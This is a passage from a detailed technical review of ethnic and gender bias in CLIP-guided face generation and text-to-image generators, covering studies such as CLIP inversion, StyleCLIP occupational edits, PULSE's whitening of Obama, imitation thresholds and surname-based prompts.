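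The choice of search space also affects which faces a user can get from the generator. StyleGAN normally feeds one list of 512 numbers to all its layers. Patashnik and colleagues gave each layer its own list, and Pinkney and Li note that this larger space can represent far more images. It may therefore include a face that StyleGAN can't produce from a single list.

The search can also stop before it reaches a good face that the generator could make, which could create a separate ethnic gap. If every search starts from the same White-looking face, a penalty on distance from that face will probably limit the likeness of East Asian or Black public figures more than that of White ones. A longer search would not remove this gap, because the penalty remains.

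A search can raise the CLIP score without changing what the picture shows, because tiny changes to an image can be enough to raise it. In one test in *FuseDream* (2021), a search meant to turn a dog into a cat raised the score, but the picture still showed the dog. *VQGAN-CLIP* reduces this problem by scoring altered copies of each picture. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) also recommends altered copies, since CLIP's gradients can be noisy. A high score is weak evidence that the search has worked. In Pinkney and Li's comparison across 64 prompts, a direct search of StyleGAN codes had an average score of 0.321, slightly above the 0.316 of their own method, but its faces had more visible flaws.

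### What would contradict the model

The two-part model is an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured a and b for public figures, and real embeddings are unlikely to divide so neatly. Still, experiments could prove the model's predictions wrong.

When the individual part is small, many faces from the group score almost equally well, so different starting points should produce different people. Two poorly learned names from the same group should also have nearly the same best-scoring face. For two names like B, the best-scoring faces would have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.64 for two names like A.

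Alper and colleagues tested similar ideas on generators that take a name as a prompt. They had each generator draw four faces per name and measured how much the four differed, and how closely their average resembled the average for any other name. In the basic Stable Diffusion XL model, differences among the four faces alone explained about 55% of the variation in likeness to the real person, while resemblance to another name's average explained only about 13%. This supports the first prediction much more than the second. However, unfamiliar names tended to produce faces that fitted their demographic associations, and *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) likewise found that generators use names as proxies for ethnicity and sex. These generators had also learned names from their own training pictures, so the results don't show the effect of CLIP alone.

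A direct test would compare the likeness in guided portraits with CLIP's ability to tell each person from others of the same group. This explanation would be wrong if guidance regularly produced good likenesses of people whose names CLIP could not tell apart from others in their group. It would also be wrong if, on real photographs of a person, CLIP scored the correct name far above the names of others in the group, but a typical face from the group still scored higher with that name than the photographs did.

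## Experiments with face generators steered by CLIP

Nobody appears to have compared how closely CLIP-guided portraits resemble public figures from different ethnic groups. Existing experiments can still help separate CLIP's contribution to a poor portrait from the generator's, because some tested CLIP alone and others tested generators without CLIP.

### Drawing with CLIP alone

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, did without a generator altogether. Their program starts from random noise and changes the pixels themselves until the picture scores high with a text. Researchers call this inversion, since it works back from a text embedding to a picture. For a picture x and a prompt p, the program maximises:

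cos[V(A(x)), T(p)] − α × TV(x) − β × ‖x‖₁

V and T are CLIP's image and text encoders. A is a random alteration, such as a rotation or a change of colour, which makes it harder to raise the score without changing what the picture shows. TV(x) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term sums the pixel values. Both penalties discourage meaningless noise. Over the 3,400 steps of the search, the picture grows from 64 to 224 pixels across.

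Kazemi and colleagues describe the pictures they got from celebrities' names as "completely recognizable". If so, CLIP's embeddings of at least some names contain a good deal of information about the person's face, because the method used no generator that could have supplied realistic facial features. But the researchers judged the likeness by eye and knew whose name they had used. In a fairer test, people would have tried to identify the pictures without being told the names.

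Names also produced sexual imagery, far more often for women than for men. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of nine celebrities, five of them women, and ran Stable Diffusion's safety filter on them. The table gives the average number of flagged pictures per name, with the range in brackets. All three models use the ViT-B/16 design.

| CLIP model | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
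| OpenAI | 66.2 (9–94) | 14.0 (7–22) |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 36.8 (20–53) | 11.0 (3–19) |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 17.2 (6–43) | 10.5 (1–25) |

Some of the flags may be false alarms, since the filter also flagged pictures made from the prompts "A beautiful landscape" and "The map of the African continent". But the filter isn't the only evidence for the association, since many of the words whose embeddings lay closest to some of the women's names were sexual.

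The study did not compare ethnic groups, and its results cover only five women, too few for such a comparison. It does show that CLIP can associate a name with much besides a face. A search for a higher score may then mainly change the body, clothes or pose. A generator that makes only cropped portraits can't make those changes, so the search might exaggerate make-up or expression instead, though this is conjecture.

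The same method revealed strong gender stereotypes. A second CLIP model classified all 100 pictures for each of "nurse", "kindergarten teacher" and "midwife" as women. It classified 97 to 99 of the 100 pictures for each of "mechanic", "firefighter" and "construction worker" as men. It also classified at least 96 of the 100 pictures as men for both "a person with a low-paying job" and "a person with a high-paying job", so CLIP seems to favour men unless the job is strongly associated with women.

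Even a slight preference can produce such lopsided results. Suppose pictures of male mechanics score 0.31 with the prompt and otherwise similar pictures of female mechanics score 0.30. A search that always finds the highest-scoring picture will produce a man every time. Small ethnic differences in CLIP's scores could lead to large differences in guided portraits in the same way.

Kazemi and colleagues also compared models trained on different amounts of data. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, produced visibly better pictures than models trained on 12 million and 15 million. They again judged this by eye, and the datasets differed in content as well as size, so the comparison fits the idea that names with few photographs produce poor portraits but doesn't test it. The researchers warn that CLIP may not behave the same way in other uses as it does under inversion.

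### Changing a face with an occupation

Tanjim, Singh and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing* (2024), studied edits to existing pictures, using 14 occupations and three systems. Two were versions of StyleCLIP with StyleGAN2 generators, one trained on the 70,000 Flickr portraits in FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) and the other on about 30,000 stock photographs of people at work. The third, InstructPix2Pix, edits pictures according to a written instruction. It is built on Stable Diffusion and uses CLIP only to encode the text.

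The prompts included an occupation but no race or gender. In the published examples, "software engineer" and "executive officer" lightened a person's skin, and "carpenter" gave a woman a goatee. A separate test of how CLIP ranks photographs suggests one reason. CLIP often ranked female plumbers too low, and heat maps showed that the face influenced the score for one of these women, while the tools influenced the score for a male plumber. If a face affects the score for "plumber", a generator can raise that score by changing the face.

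To measure the changes, Tanjim and colleagues edited 40 pictures per occupation with each system. They ran a classifier trained on FairFace before and after each edit, which gives a probability for each of seven races. The shift in apparent race is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

shift = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p₇ − q₇)²]

Here p is the original picture and q is the edited one. They calculated the shift in gender in the same way and used another classifier to score how well the result fitted the occupation. The table shows averages before any correction and after each of two corrections.

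| System | Measure | Uncorrected | Text correction | Image correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleCLIP, FFHQ | Race shift | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.085 |
| | Gender shift | 0.301 | 0.236 | 0.177 |
| | Occupation score | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| StyleCLIP, stock photographs | Race shift | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.090 |
| | Gender shift | 0.266 | 0.169 | 0.091 |
| | Occupation score | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
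| InstructPix2Pix | Race shift | 0.194 | 0.174 | 0.152 |
| | Gender shift | 0.351 | 0.290 | 0.126 |
| | Occupation score | 0.346 | 0.151 | 0.239 |

The race figures are hard to interpret. Tanjim and colleagues call the measure a root mean squared error, but their printed formula adds the squared differences without averaging them. If the classifier's output for a face went from certainly Black to certainly White, the shift would be 1.41 by that formula, or 0.53 with averaging. The 0.194 for InstructPix2Pix could correspond to a complete change of race in about 14% or 36% of pictures, depending on the formula, or to smaller changes in many more. The measure also has no direction, so it can't show whether faces usually became whiter. The main results include no edits with a neutral prompt, which would have shown how much the classifier's output changes merely because software redrew the face.

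The text correction uses lists of words to find the directions in which embeddings vary with race and gender, then subtracts the prompt's component along those directions. It did little to reduce the race shift. The image correction adjusts the finished edit for another 50 or 100 steps, keeping a high CLIP score with the prompt while pulling the picture back toward the original. It uses ArcFace to compare the two faces and a second network to compare their general appearance. It reduced the race shift by 22% to 45% and the gender shift by 41% to 66%, but also lowered the occupation score by 13% to 31%.

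Neither correction would work for steering a portrait toward a named person. Subtracting race from the embedding of a Korean actor's name could remove information needed for the portrait. The image correction preserves the original face, which the user wants to replace. One could instead compare the edit with a photograph of the actor, but then much of the likeness would come from ArcFace and the result would be less informative about CLIP.

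The two versions of StyleCLIP also had different race shifts, 0.109 and 0.165, although both used CLIP for the same occupations. The prompts were worded slightly differently, and the stock photographs showed more of the body. Still, the generator and its pictures evidently influence how much a face changes.

Researchers have studied named targets less carefully. In an informal trial in 2021, a programmer used StyleCLIP to steer a portrait of Mark Zuckerberg toward Elon Musk and other targets, choosing the strength of each edit by hand. Steering toward the cartoon hero Goku gave Zuckerberg larger, darker hair and paler skin but left a realistic human face. Asking for flared nostrils, which the original portrait barely showed, changed the whole structure of his face. The programmer selected which pictures to show and did not measure likeness or compare ethnic groups.

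### What StyleGAN draws without CLIP

StyleGAN learns from pictures without text, so researchers can measure its ethnic bias separately from CLIP's. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 pictures from FFHQ, of which 69% were labelled white, 4% Black and 27% neither. StyleGAN2-ADA, trained on FFHQ, produced faces in nearly the same proportions. The researchers then trained three more generators on 12,000 FairFace pictures each, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. Each generator reproduced the mix it was trained on to within the margin of error.

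Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, in *FairStyle* (2022), found a slightly larger imbalance in StyleGAN2's generated faces than in FFHQ. They report how far each group's share is from an even split, which converts to about 64% White, 14% Asian and 2.5% Black faces in FFHQ, and 67%, 12% and 1.8% in StyleGAN2's output. CLIP assigned the group labels, so its errors may affect the comparison.

Many programs make the imbalance worse through truncation, which moves each latent code toward the average code:

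new code = average code + γ × (code − average code)

Truncation leaves faces unchanged at γ = 1 and turns them all into the same average face at γ = 0. When Maluleke and colleagues set γ to 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to 0%. In the generator trained on 80% Black faces, truncation increased the Black share, so the technique increases the share of whichever group is in the majority. Developers still have a reason to use it, because crowd workers judged the faces made at γ = 0.5 to be more realistic than untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

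The training mix also affected image quality, at least for the best pictures. Of the 25 highest-ranked white faces, 62% came from the generator trained mostly on white people and none from the one trained mostly on Black people, after weighting for how many white faces each produced. For Black faces, 57% came from the mostly Black generator and 24% from the mostly white one. Among the top 500 faces of each group, the three generators had nearly equal shares. Workers also ranked white faces higher overall, but they preferred white people in 55.2% of comparisons between real photographs too, so some of the apparent difference in quality must come from the photographs or the workers.

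Another possible source of bias is the discriminator, the network that scores how real a picture looks during StyleGAN's training. The generator learns to raise this score. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) had StyleGAN3's discriminator score every picture in FFHQ. Raters perceived 74% of the 100 highest-scoring faces as white and none as Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest-scoring. Brighter pictures scored higher, but brightness explained only part of the difference. On 1,043 other photographs, white men with short hair scored highest and Black men with long hair lowest, whereas women's scores differed little by race.

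Grissom and colleagues conclude that a biased discriminator will also make the generator biased. That is plausible for subtle features, but Maluleke and colleagues found that a closely related generator reproduced the racial mix of its training data. A search like StyleCLIP's also doesn't use the discriminator, so the discriminator can affect a guided portrait only through what the generator learned during training.

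StyleGAN may be able to draw a group's faces even if few of its random outputs show that group. *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) generated 10,000 random faces, which were mostly Caucasian. It then trained a classifier to find the direction in StyleGAN's latent codes that leads to each demographic group, and added that direction to random codes. This greatly reduced the imbalance without retraining the generator. However, a particular person's face is harder to draw than a typical Black or Asian face.

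### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020, a user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that makes sharp portraits from blurred ones, and got a picture of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), PULSE also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. Neither CLIP nor the subjects' names can have caused these errors, because OpenAI had not yet released CLIP and PULSE received no names.

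*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) searches StyleGAN's latent codes for a face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. It starts from a random code and takes 100 steps to reduce the difference. Many faces shrink to almost the same few pixels, so the program returns one of them with no way to determine which is right.

PULSE's creators thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took a similar view, writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (quoted in VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*). The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search method. He used other search methods with the same StyleGAN model and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture. Others objected to treating the problem as purely technical. Deborah Raji, who studies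 AI accountability, told The Verge that it was negligent not to have tested the program on people of colour. *Representing the Underrepresented* reports that Timnit Gebru, then at Google, traced such biases to wider social disparities. LeCun later acknowledged that AI bias has several causes.

Menon and colleagues tested some of the technical explanations in a revised version of their paper. Changing the size of the region of latent codes they searched made no apparent difference, and neither did starting from many random codes. This seems to conflict with Klingemann's result, although he may have changed more than the starting point. They also checked how often PULSE found any matching face for people in FairFace. It succeeded for 79.2% of Black people, 83.4% of White people and 87.0% to 90.2% of the other groups. These differences are too small to explain why so many groups came out white,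 and White people did not have the highest success rate. A success also meant only that the generated face matched the blurred pixels, whatever its apparent race. The researchers concluded that StyleGAN was the likely source, and cited an earlier analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were White.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, show how a search can magnify an imbalance in the data. Suppose 80% of the training pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and a blurred picture is twice as likely to have come from any given cat as from any given dog. The probability that it shows a dog is still:

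0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

A program that always gives the most likely answer will therefore draw a dog, and it will never draw a cat if no blurred picture makes a cat more likely than this one does. A program that picks at random according to the probabilities, a method Jalal and colleagues call posterior sampling, will draw a cat one time in three.

They tested both approaches on generators trained with this mix of animals. The table shows how many animals each method turned into the wrong species, starting from 8 × 8 pixel pictures.

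| Method | Cats drawn as dogs (of 125) | Dogs drawn as cats (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 (81%) | 10 (2%) |
| Posterior sampling | 70 (56%) | 59 (12%) |

When cats were the majority, PULSE got 123 of 125 dogs wrong but only one of 500 cats. The data therefore determined the direction of the error, but much of its size came from the method. Posterior sampling made similar numbers of errors in both directions, but the minority still had a much higher error rate because it was smaller. Both methods used the same StyleGAN2 generators, so the generators can't explain the difference in their results.

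Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, found a similar interaction with human faces. They trained several methods on balanced FairFace pictures and on a subset that copied the racial mix of common face datasets. One diffusion method was the least fair when trained on the skewed pictures and the closest to fair when trained on the balanced ones. The fairness of posterior sampling changed little between the two. Even with balanced data, every method failed the researchers' statistical test for fairness, so LeCun and Klingemann were each right about part of the problem.

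### How much the generator could explain

The generator's effect is probably largest when software makes random faces and CLIP picks the best one. Suppose CLIP recognises everybody perfectly, so any ethnic gap comes from the generator. Suppose also that one in 1,000 generated faces from a person's own group resembles that person. With FFHQ's proportions, 1,000 random faces include about 690 white ones and 40 Black ones. The chance that at least one is a good likeness is then about 50% for a white public figure and 4% for a Black one. Truncation at 0.5 would reduce the 4% almost to zero.

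A step-by-step search should depend less on these proportions, since it can move toward rare faces instead of waiting for one to appear. It also has more information about ethnicity than PULSE could get from a few blurred pixels, because CLIP usually detects apparent ethnicity quite well, particularly for East Asian and Black faces. PULSE also kept the codes for StyleGAN's different layers close together so that the faces would look realistic, while StyleCLIP lets them vary separately. Menon and colleagues note that with this freedom the face generator can reproduce even pictures of cats. StyleCLIP can therefore probably reach many faces that PULSE could not, but they may look less realistic, and penalties on moving far from the starting portrait still limit the search.

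In StyleCLIP, the generator could account for anything from a small part of a poor likeness to most of it, depending on the starting face and the penalties. The generator is a more likely cause when the portrait has the wrong apparent ethnicity, as in the PULSE case. When the apparent ethnicity is right but the face is generic, it is at least as plausible that CLIP learned the name poorly, because the generator can evidently produce faces from that group.

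## Image generators prompted with names and nationalities

When a generator such as Stable Diffusion is prompted with a name, it uses at most CLIP's text encoder. A poor portrait can come from too few pictures of the person in the generator's own training data, from the way the encoder represents the name, or from the face the generator produces when it hasn't learned what the person looks like.

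### How many pictures a likeness takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the imitation threshold, the number of training images of a person above which a generator produces a recognisable likeness. The ideal experiment would train one generator many times with different numbers of pictures of the same person, but that is far too expensive. They instead compared 400 celebrities and 400 politicians in four existing generators whose training data are public. The method goes as follows:

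1. The researchers search the training captions for a person's name and take up to 100,000 of the matching pictures.
2. A face-recognition model compares the faces in those pictures with up to ten reference photographs, and only pictures that show the person count. On average, about 60% of the captions that contain a name come with a picture that passes this check.
3. The generator draws 1,000 pictures of the person, 200 for each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of" followed by the name.
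4. The face-recognition model compares the generated faces with the ten most similar training pictures. The average cosine similarity is the person's likeness score.
5. With everyone sorted by number of training pictures, an algorithm finds the first point at which the average likeness score jumps.

The table shows the number of pictures at which this jump occurred. LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs in many languages.

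| Generator | Training data | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 |

The researchers' first estimates were lower. For both versions 1.1 and 1.5, they were 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, they were 527 for celebrities and 369 for politicians.

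The estimates are less precise than they may appear. Verma and colleagues give the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. They repeated the estimate on 1,000 random subsets of people, and the smaller number seems to be the standard error of the average over those repeats, since 85 / √1,000 is about 2.7. That error would shrink further with more repeats, so the larger number is a better guide to how far off the threshold might be.

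The word "threshold" also suggests a sharper boundary than the data show. Likeness scores rise from near 0 for people with few pictures to about 0.5 for the most photographed. An algorithm that looks for jumps can divide even a steady rise into steps, and in the first version of the analysis it found a second jump for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 8,571 pictures of a celebrity. The results are therefore consistent with the gradual, logarithmic rise that Udandarao and colleagues found in their test of portraits.

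Two checks support the method. In the first, fifteen people rated how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled the real ones. Half of the celebrities were below the threshold. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the automatic scores, and the threshold agreed with the raters in 82.5% of cases on whether the generator had produced a likeness. In the second, the researchers further trained an existing generator on people it had not seen before, and it needed about 250 pictures of each person to imitate them. This is stronger evidence that the number of pictures matters, because the researchers controlled that number.

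An image generator seems to need many more pictures of a person to draw them than CLIP needs to name them. In the identity inference test, the largest CLIP model could name about three in five people who appeared 25 to 50 times in LAION-400M. The generator trained on the same dataset needed more than 400 appearances. The two tests measured different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, with 100 captioned photographs of a politician, CLIP may be able to pick their name from a list while a generator can't draw them.

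### What the threshold depends on

Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more pictures than versions 1.1 and 1.5, and Verma and colleagues suspect that its text encoder is the reason. The earlier versions use OpenAI's CLIP, while version 2.1 uses a model from the OpenCLIP project. If the researchers are right, the number of photographs a generator needs depends partly on the quality of CLIP's embedding for a name. But version 2.1 was also trained on different data. The researchers point out that all the 1.x versions had nearly the same threshold for politicians, but those versions share both an encoder and a data source, so this doesn't show whether the encoder or the data made the difference.

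The kind of photograph also matters. Celebrities had a higher threshold than politicians in every generator. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities. Appearing alone makes it easier for a generator to connect the name with the right face. A generator could therefore produce better likenesses of one group of public figures than of another with equally many pictures, if the first appears mostly in portraits and the second mostly in crowds.

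The study did not compare ethnic groups. It assumes that people with the same number of pictures are equally easy to imitate, which would hide a difference between groups. To check this assumption, the researchers compared people whose counts differed by fewer than ten and found an average difference in likeness score of 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. The same check gave negative values for artists' styles, so positive and negative differences apparently cancel out in the average. If a generator drew White celebrities noticeably better than Asian ones with the same number of pictures, the average over all pairs could still be close to zero.

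If the threshold is the same for everyone, a shortage of photographs would mainly harm people of middling fame. Suppose one group's politicians have half as many captioned pictures as equally famous politicians from another group, and the threshold is about 300 pictures. A politician who would otherwise have 500 pictures has 250 and falls below the threshold. A head of government with 5,000 instead of 10,000 is still far above it, and a mayor with 50 instead of 100 would be below it either way. A test that covers only world-famous people could therefore miss most of the gap between the groups.

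### Names and pictures that the count gets wrong

Some people's generated likenesses were much better than their number of pictures would predict. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures in LAION-2B, but her likeness score for Stable Diffusion 1.1 was 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers found another 12,177 pictures under Thandie Newton, the spelling she long used. The text encoder gives the two spellings embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the generator could apply what it had learned from one spelling to the other.

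This is encouraging for people whose names have several English spellings, since photographs divided between two similar spellings can still be useful. But Thandiwe and Thandie differ by only one letter, so the case is weak evidence about names such as Tony Leung and Leung Chiu-wai, which share only a surname.

The list of celebrities contains other names that probably led to undercounting. It gives 764 pictures for "Ziyi Zhang", although English captions often put this Chinese actress's surname first, and 980 for "Christiano Ronaldo", which misspells the footballer's first name. Such undercounts could mislead anyone who reused the figures to compare ethnic groups. Suppose a generator needs 400 pictures to learn anyone's face, but the search finds only half of the pictures of Chinese actors because their names vary. Their threshold would then appear to be 200, as if the generator learned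 their faces more easily than other people's.

The generator produced poor likenesses of some other people despite having plenty of pictures of them. Only six of the 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, an American actress, show her alone. Sofia Hellqvist, now a Swedish princess, is alone in 67 of 1,296, and the social media star Charli D'Amelio is alone in 82 of 472. A caption under a group photograph seldom makes clear which face belongs to which name, so the generator has little to learn from. Verma and colleagues found no single cause that explained all the poor likenesses of this kind.

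### Faces drawn from a surname

A generator trained on too few pictures of a person may still be influenced by the surname. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a surname alone in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They used prompts such as "A person with the last name Chen" and asked for a plain identity photograph. They chose 50 surnames common among different racial groups in the United States, and did the same for 50 places and 50 occupations. Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo each generated 100 pictures per prompt.

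In terms of the two-part model of a name, these prompts contain a shared part but no individual one. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned each face to a racial category, and the researchers compared the results with census data. They measured the gap as:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

Here p is each category's share of the pictures and q is its share in the census. If 40% of the people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and a generator draws only White people, the distance is 0.4.

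For surnames, the average distance was about 0.30 for Imagen and Flux and 0.52 for Stable Diffusion, but it varied widely between names. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which clearly indicate a national origin, it was below 0.1 in all three generators. All three drew too few Black people for surnames that many Black Americans have, such as Charles, and Imagen's shortfall was the largest. The classifier labelled only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 pictures as Black, and Imagen fell short of the census share of Black people wherever that share was above 5%.

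An unfamiliar name could therefore lead to different errors for different groups. A generator will probably draw a Korean-looking stranger when prompted for a little-known Korean politician called Kim, but it may well draw someone of another ethnicity when prompted for an equally little-known Black American politician called Charles. The second error is easier to notice and would give a lower likeness score, even if the generator had learned equally little about both people. The study tested only surnames, and full names could change this because first names also carry associations.

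The default face also differs between generators. Compared with the census, Imagen and Flux drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew too few and often drew Asian people instead. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) gave an older version, Stable Diffusion XL, the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. Their classifier labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and only 3% Asian. White people made up 63% of a sample of the training data, so the generator did not simply copy its proportions.

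Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Stable Diffusion XL both have CLIP text encoders but draw very different faces by default, so using CLIP evidently doesn't determine those defaults. Neither study changed the encoder while keeping the rest of the generator the same, so they can't show how much CLIP contributes.

The racial labels are another source of error. On a sample of 300 pictures, two of the researchers had a kappa of 0.79 with each other and an average kappa of 0.72 with Gemini. Agreement on the Hispanic category was much lower, at 0.46, and Gemini often chose that label for people the researchers considered White. The results for Hispanic surnames are therefore much less reliable than those for surnames such as Chen or Kim.

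### How alike the generated faces look

Even when an image generator gets the ethnicity right, it may produce much the same face for everyone in the group. AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 pictures for each of six races, then measured how similar each face's embedding was to the others of that race. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61. In the published examples, the Middle Eastern men all have beards and brown skin, and the women appear to wear traditional dress.

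Part of this difference could come from the embeddings, if they place real Middle Eastern faces closer together than White ones. But after the researchers trained the generator further on FFHQ's varied portraits, the average similarity fell to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latino ones. The embeddings can therefore capture much more variety than the original generator produced.

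Mucher and colleagues used a different measure on their three generators. They took the average similarity of faces within a group and subtracted those faces' average similarity to faces from other groups. A larger result means the group's faces are more alike than expected from the generator's general style. They used InsightFace, the face-recognition software that Verma and colleagues had chosen after another model struggled to tell people from some groups apart.

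Black faces were more alike than those of other groups in all three generators, with a difference of 0.110 in Flux. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, White faces were more alike than Asian ones, with differences of 0.107 and 0.065. Pictures for a single surname could be far more alike than those for a whole racial group. In Imagen, the difference was 0.239 for Nguyen, 0.237 for Kim and 0.219 for Tran.

Imagen's darkest-skinned faces also seemed more similar to one another, with an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next lighter range of skin tones. But Imagen produced only 40 such faces. If many of them came from the same few prompts, the similarity could reflect those prompts as much as skin tone.

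These studies measured how much strangers resemble one another, not how much a portrait resembles a public figure. But similar faces are a disadvantage for anyone who generates many portraits and keeps the best one, because sixteen near-copies are little more likely to include a good likeness than a single portrait.

The lack of variety can also influence what people believe about a group. In a survey experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many Middle Eastern men have beards. Those who had seen six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men from the original generator gave higher estimates than those who had seen no pictures. Participants who had seen men with varied facial hair gave lower estimates.

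### Names, image quality and CLIP's judgement of edits

Adding a name to a prompt can make faces more varied. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* found that prompts such as "Indian man" produced people who looked quite alike, and that using different names produced different people. The researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 list 30 celebrities and 20 invented or little-known people for each of eight groups, defined by sex and four ethnic labels. They generated portraits with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted for realistic pictures.

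People recruited online rated the quality of these portraits from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| Generator and names | East Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, non-celebrities | 4.46 | 4.40 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 4.25 | 4.24 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.04 |

The researchers conclude that pictures of majority groups received higher ratings, but their figures support this only for the non-celebrities. White celebrities came third with Realistic Vision and last with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The differences are at most about 0.2 points, and for Stable Diffusion 2.1 they were too small to rule out chance. A sharp, realistic portrait can also show the wrong person, so quality ratings do not measure likeness. The study did not compare the celebrity portraits with photographs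 of the real celebrities.

The same raters revealed a weakness in CLIP as an automatic judge. The researchers edited each portrait in five ways, for example by adding sunglasses or making the person look older. They asked whether the two pictures showed the same person and whether the edit had worked. They then compared the answers with two common CLIP measures:

identity measure = cos[V(edited), V(original)]

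edit measure = cos[V(edited) − V(original), T(new text) − T(old text)]

V and T are CLIP's image and text encoders. The first measure should be high when the person stays the same, and the second when the picture changes as the text describes. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the human answers.

| Generator and names | Identity measure | Edit measure |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision, non-celebrities | 0.245 | 0.091 |
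| Realistic Vision, celebrities | 0.197 | 0.348 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities | 0.147 | 0.128 |

Each pair of pictures received only about three ratings, so random differences between raters would lower the correlations somewhat. Even so, correlations this low are a good reason not to use CLIP to decide whether two portraits show the same person.

The edits also worked more often for some groups than for others. Among Realistic Vision's celebrity portraits, raters considered 80.7% of the edits to Indian faces correct, but only 51.2% of those to White faces. The groups with the best-looking original portraits did not always have the most successful edits, so the editing method seems to add its own bias.

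### Nationality and traditional dress

Adding a public figure's country to a prompt can change more than the face in the picture. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop. Each model generated one picture per country and activity, for a total of 2,060.

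Alsudais judged by eye whether anyone in a picture wore traditional dress. Someone did in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. In 15.9% of the soccer and jogging pictures, people wore clothes unsuitable for sport. The rate was 18.2% for Gemini, the newer generator, and 13.6% for DALL-E 3.

Some of the traditional dress in DALL-E 3's pictures may come from OpenAI's software, which rewrites short prompts into longer ones before the image is generated. For example, a request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became a description of a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that led to traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others. It does not always refer to clothes, since a prompt may mention a traditional dish. Rewriting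 is only part of the explanation, because people still wore traditional dress in some of the soccer and jogging pictures, even though the word appeared in just 4% of the soccer prompts and 10% of the jogging prompts.

Alsudais then had three models score how well each picture matched its prompt. No prompt had asked for traditional dress, but CLIP's average score was 0.335 for pictures that showed it and 0.328 for the others. ALIGN, which works much like CLIP, and the multimodal model GPT-4.1 mini also gave higher scores to pictures with traditional dress.

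Another test compared short texts such as "A group of people from Egypt jogging" with the same texts without the country. The table shows how much higher the pictures with traditional dress scored, in standard deviations. A negative value means they scored lower.

| Scoring model | With the country | Without the country |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ALIGN | 0.26 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | −0.14 |

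ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini associated traditional dress with the country's name. Without the name, both scored ordinary clothes as a slightly better match. CLIP still scored traditional dress higher without the name, but the gap was about half as large. The remaining gap may come from the pictures' own baseline scores or from the mix of activities. Traditional dress was most common in the cooking and coffee pictures, and the texts for those activities may have higher CLIP scores.

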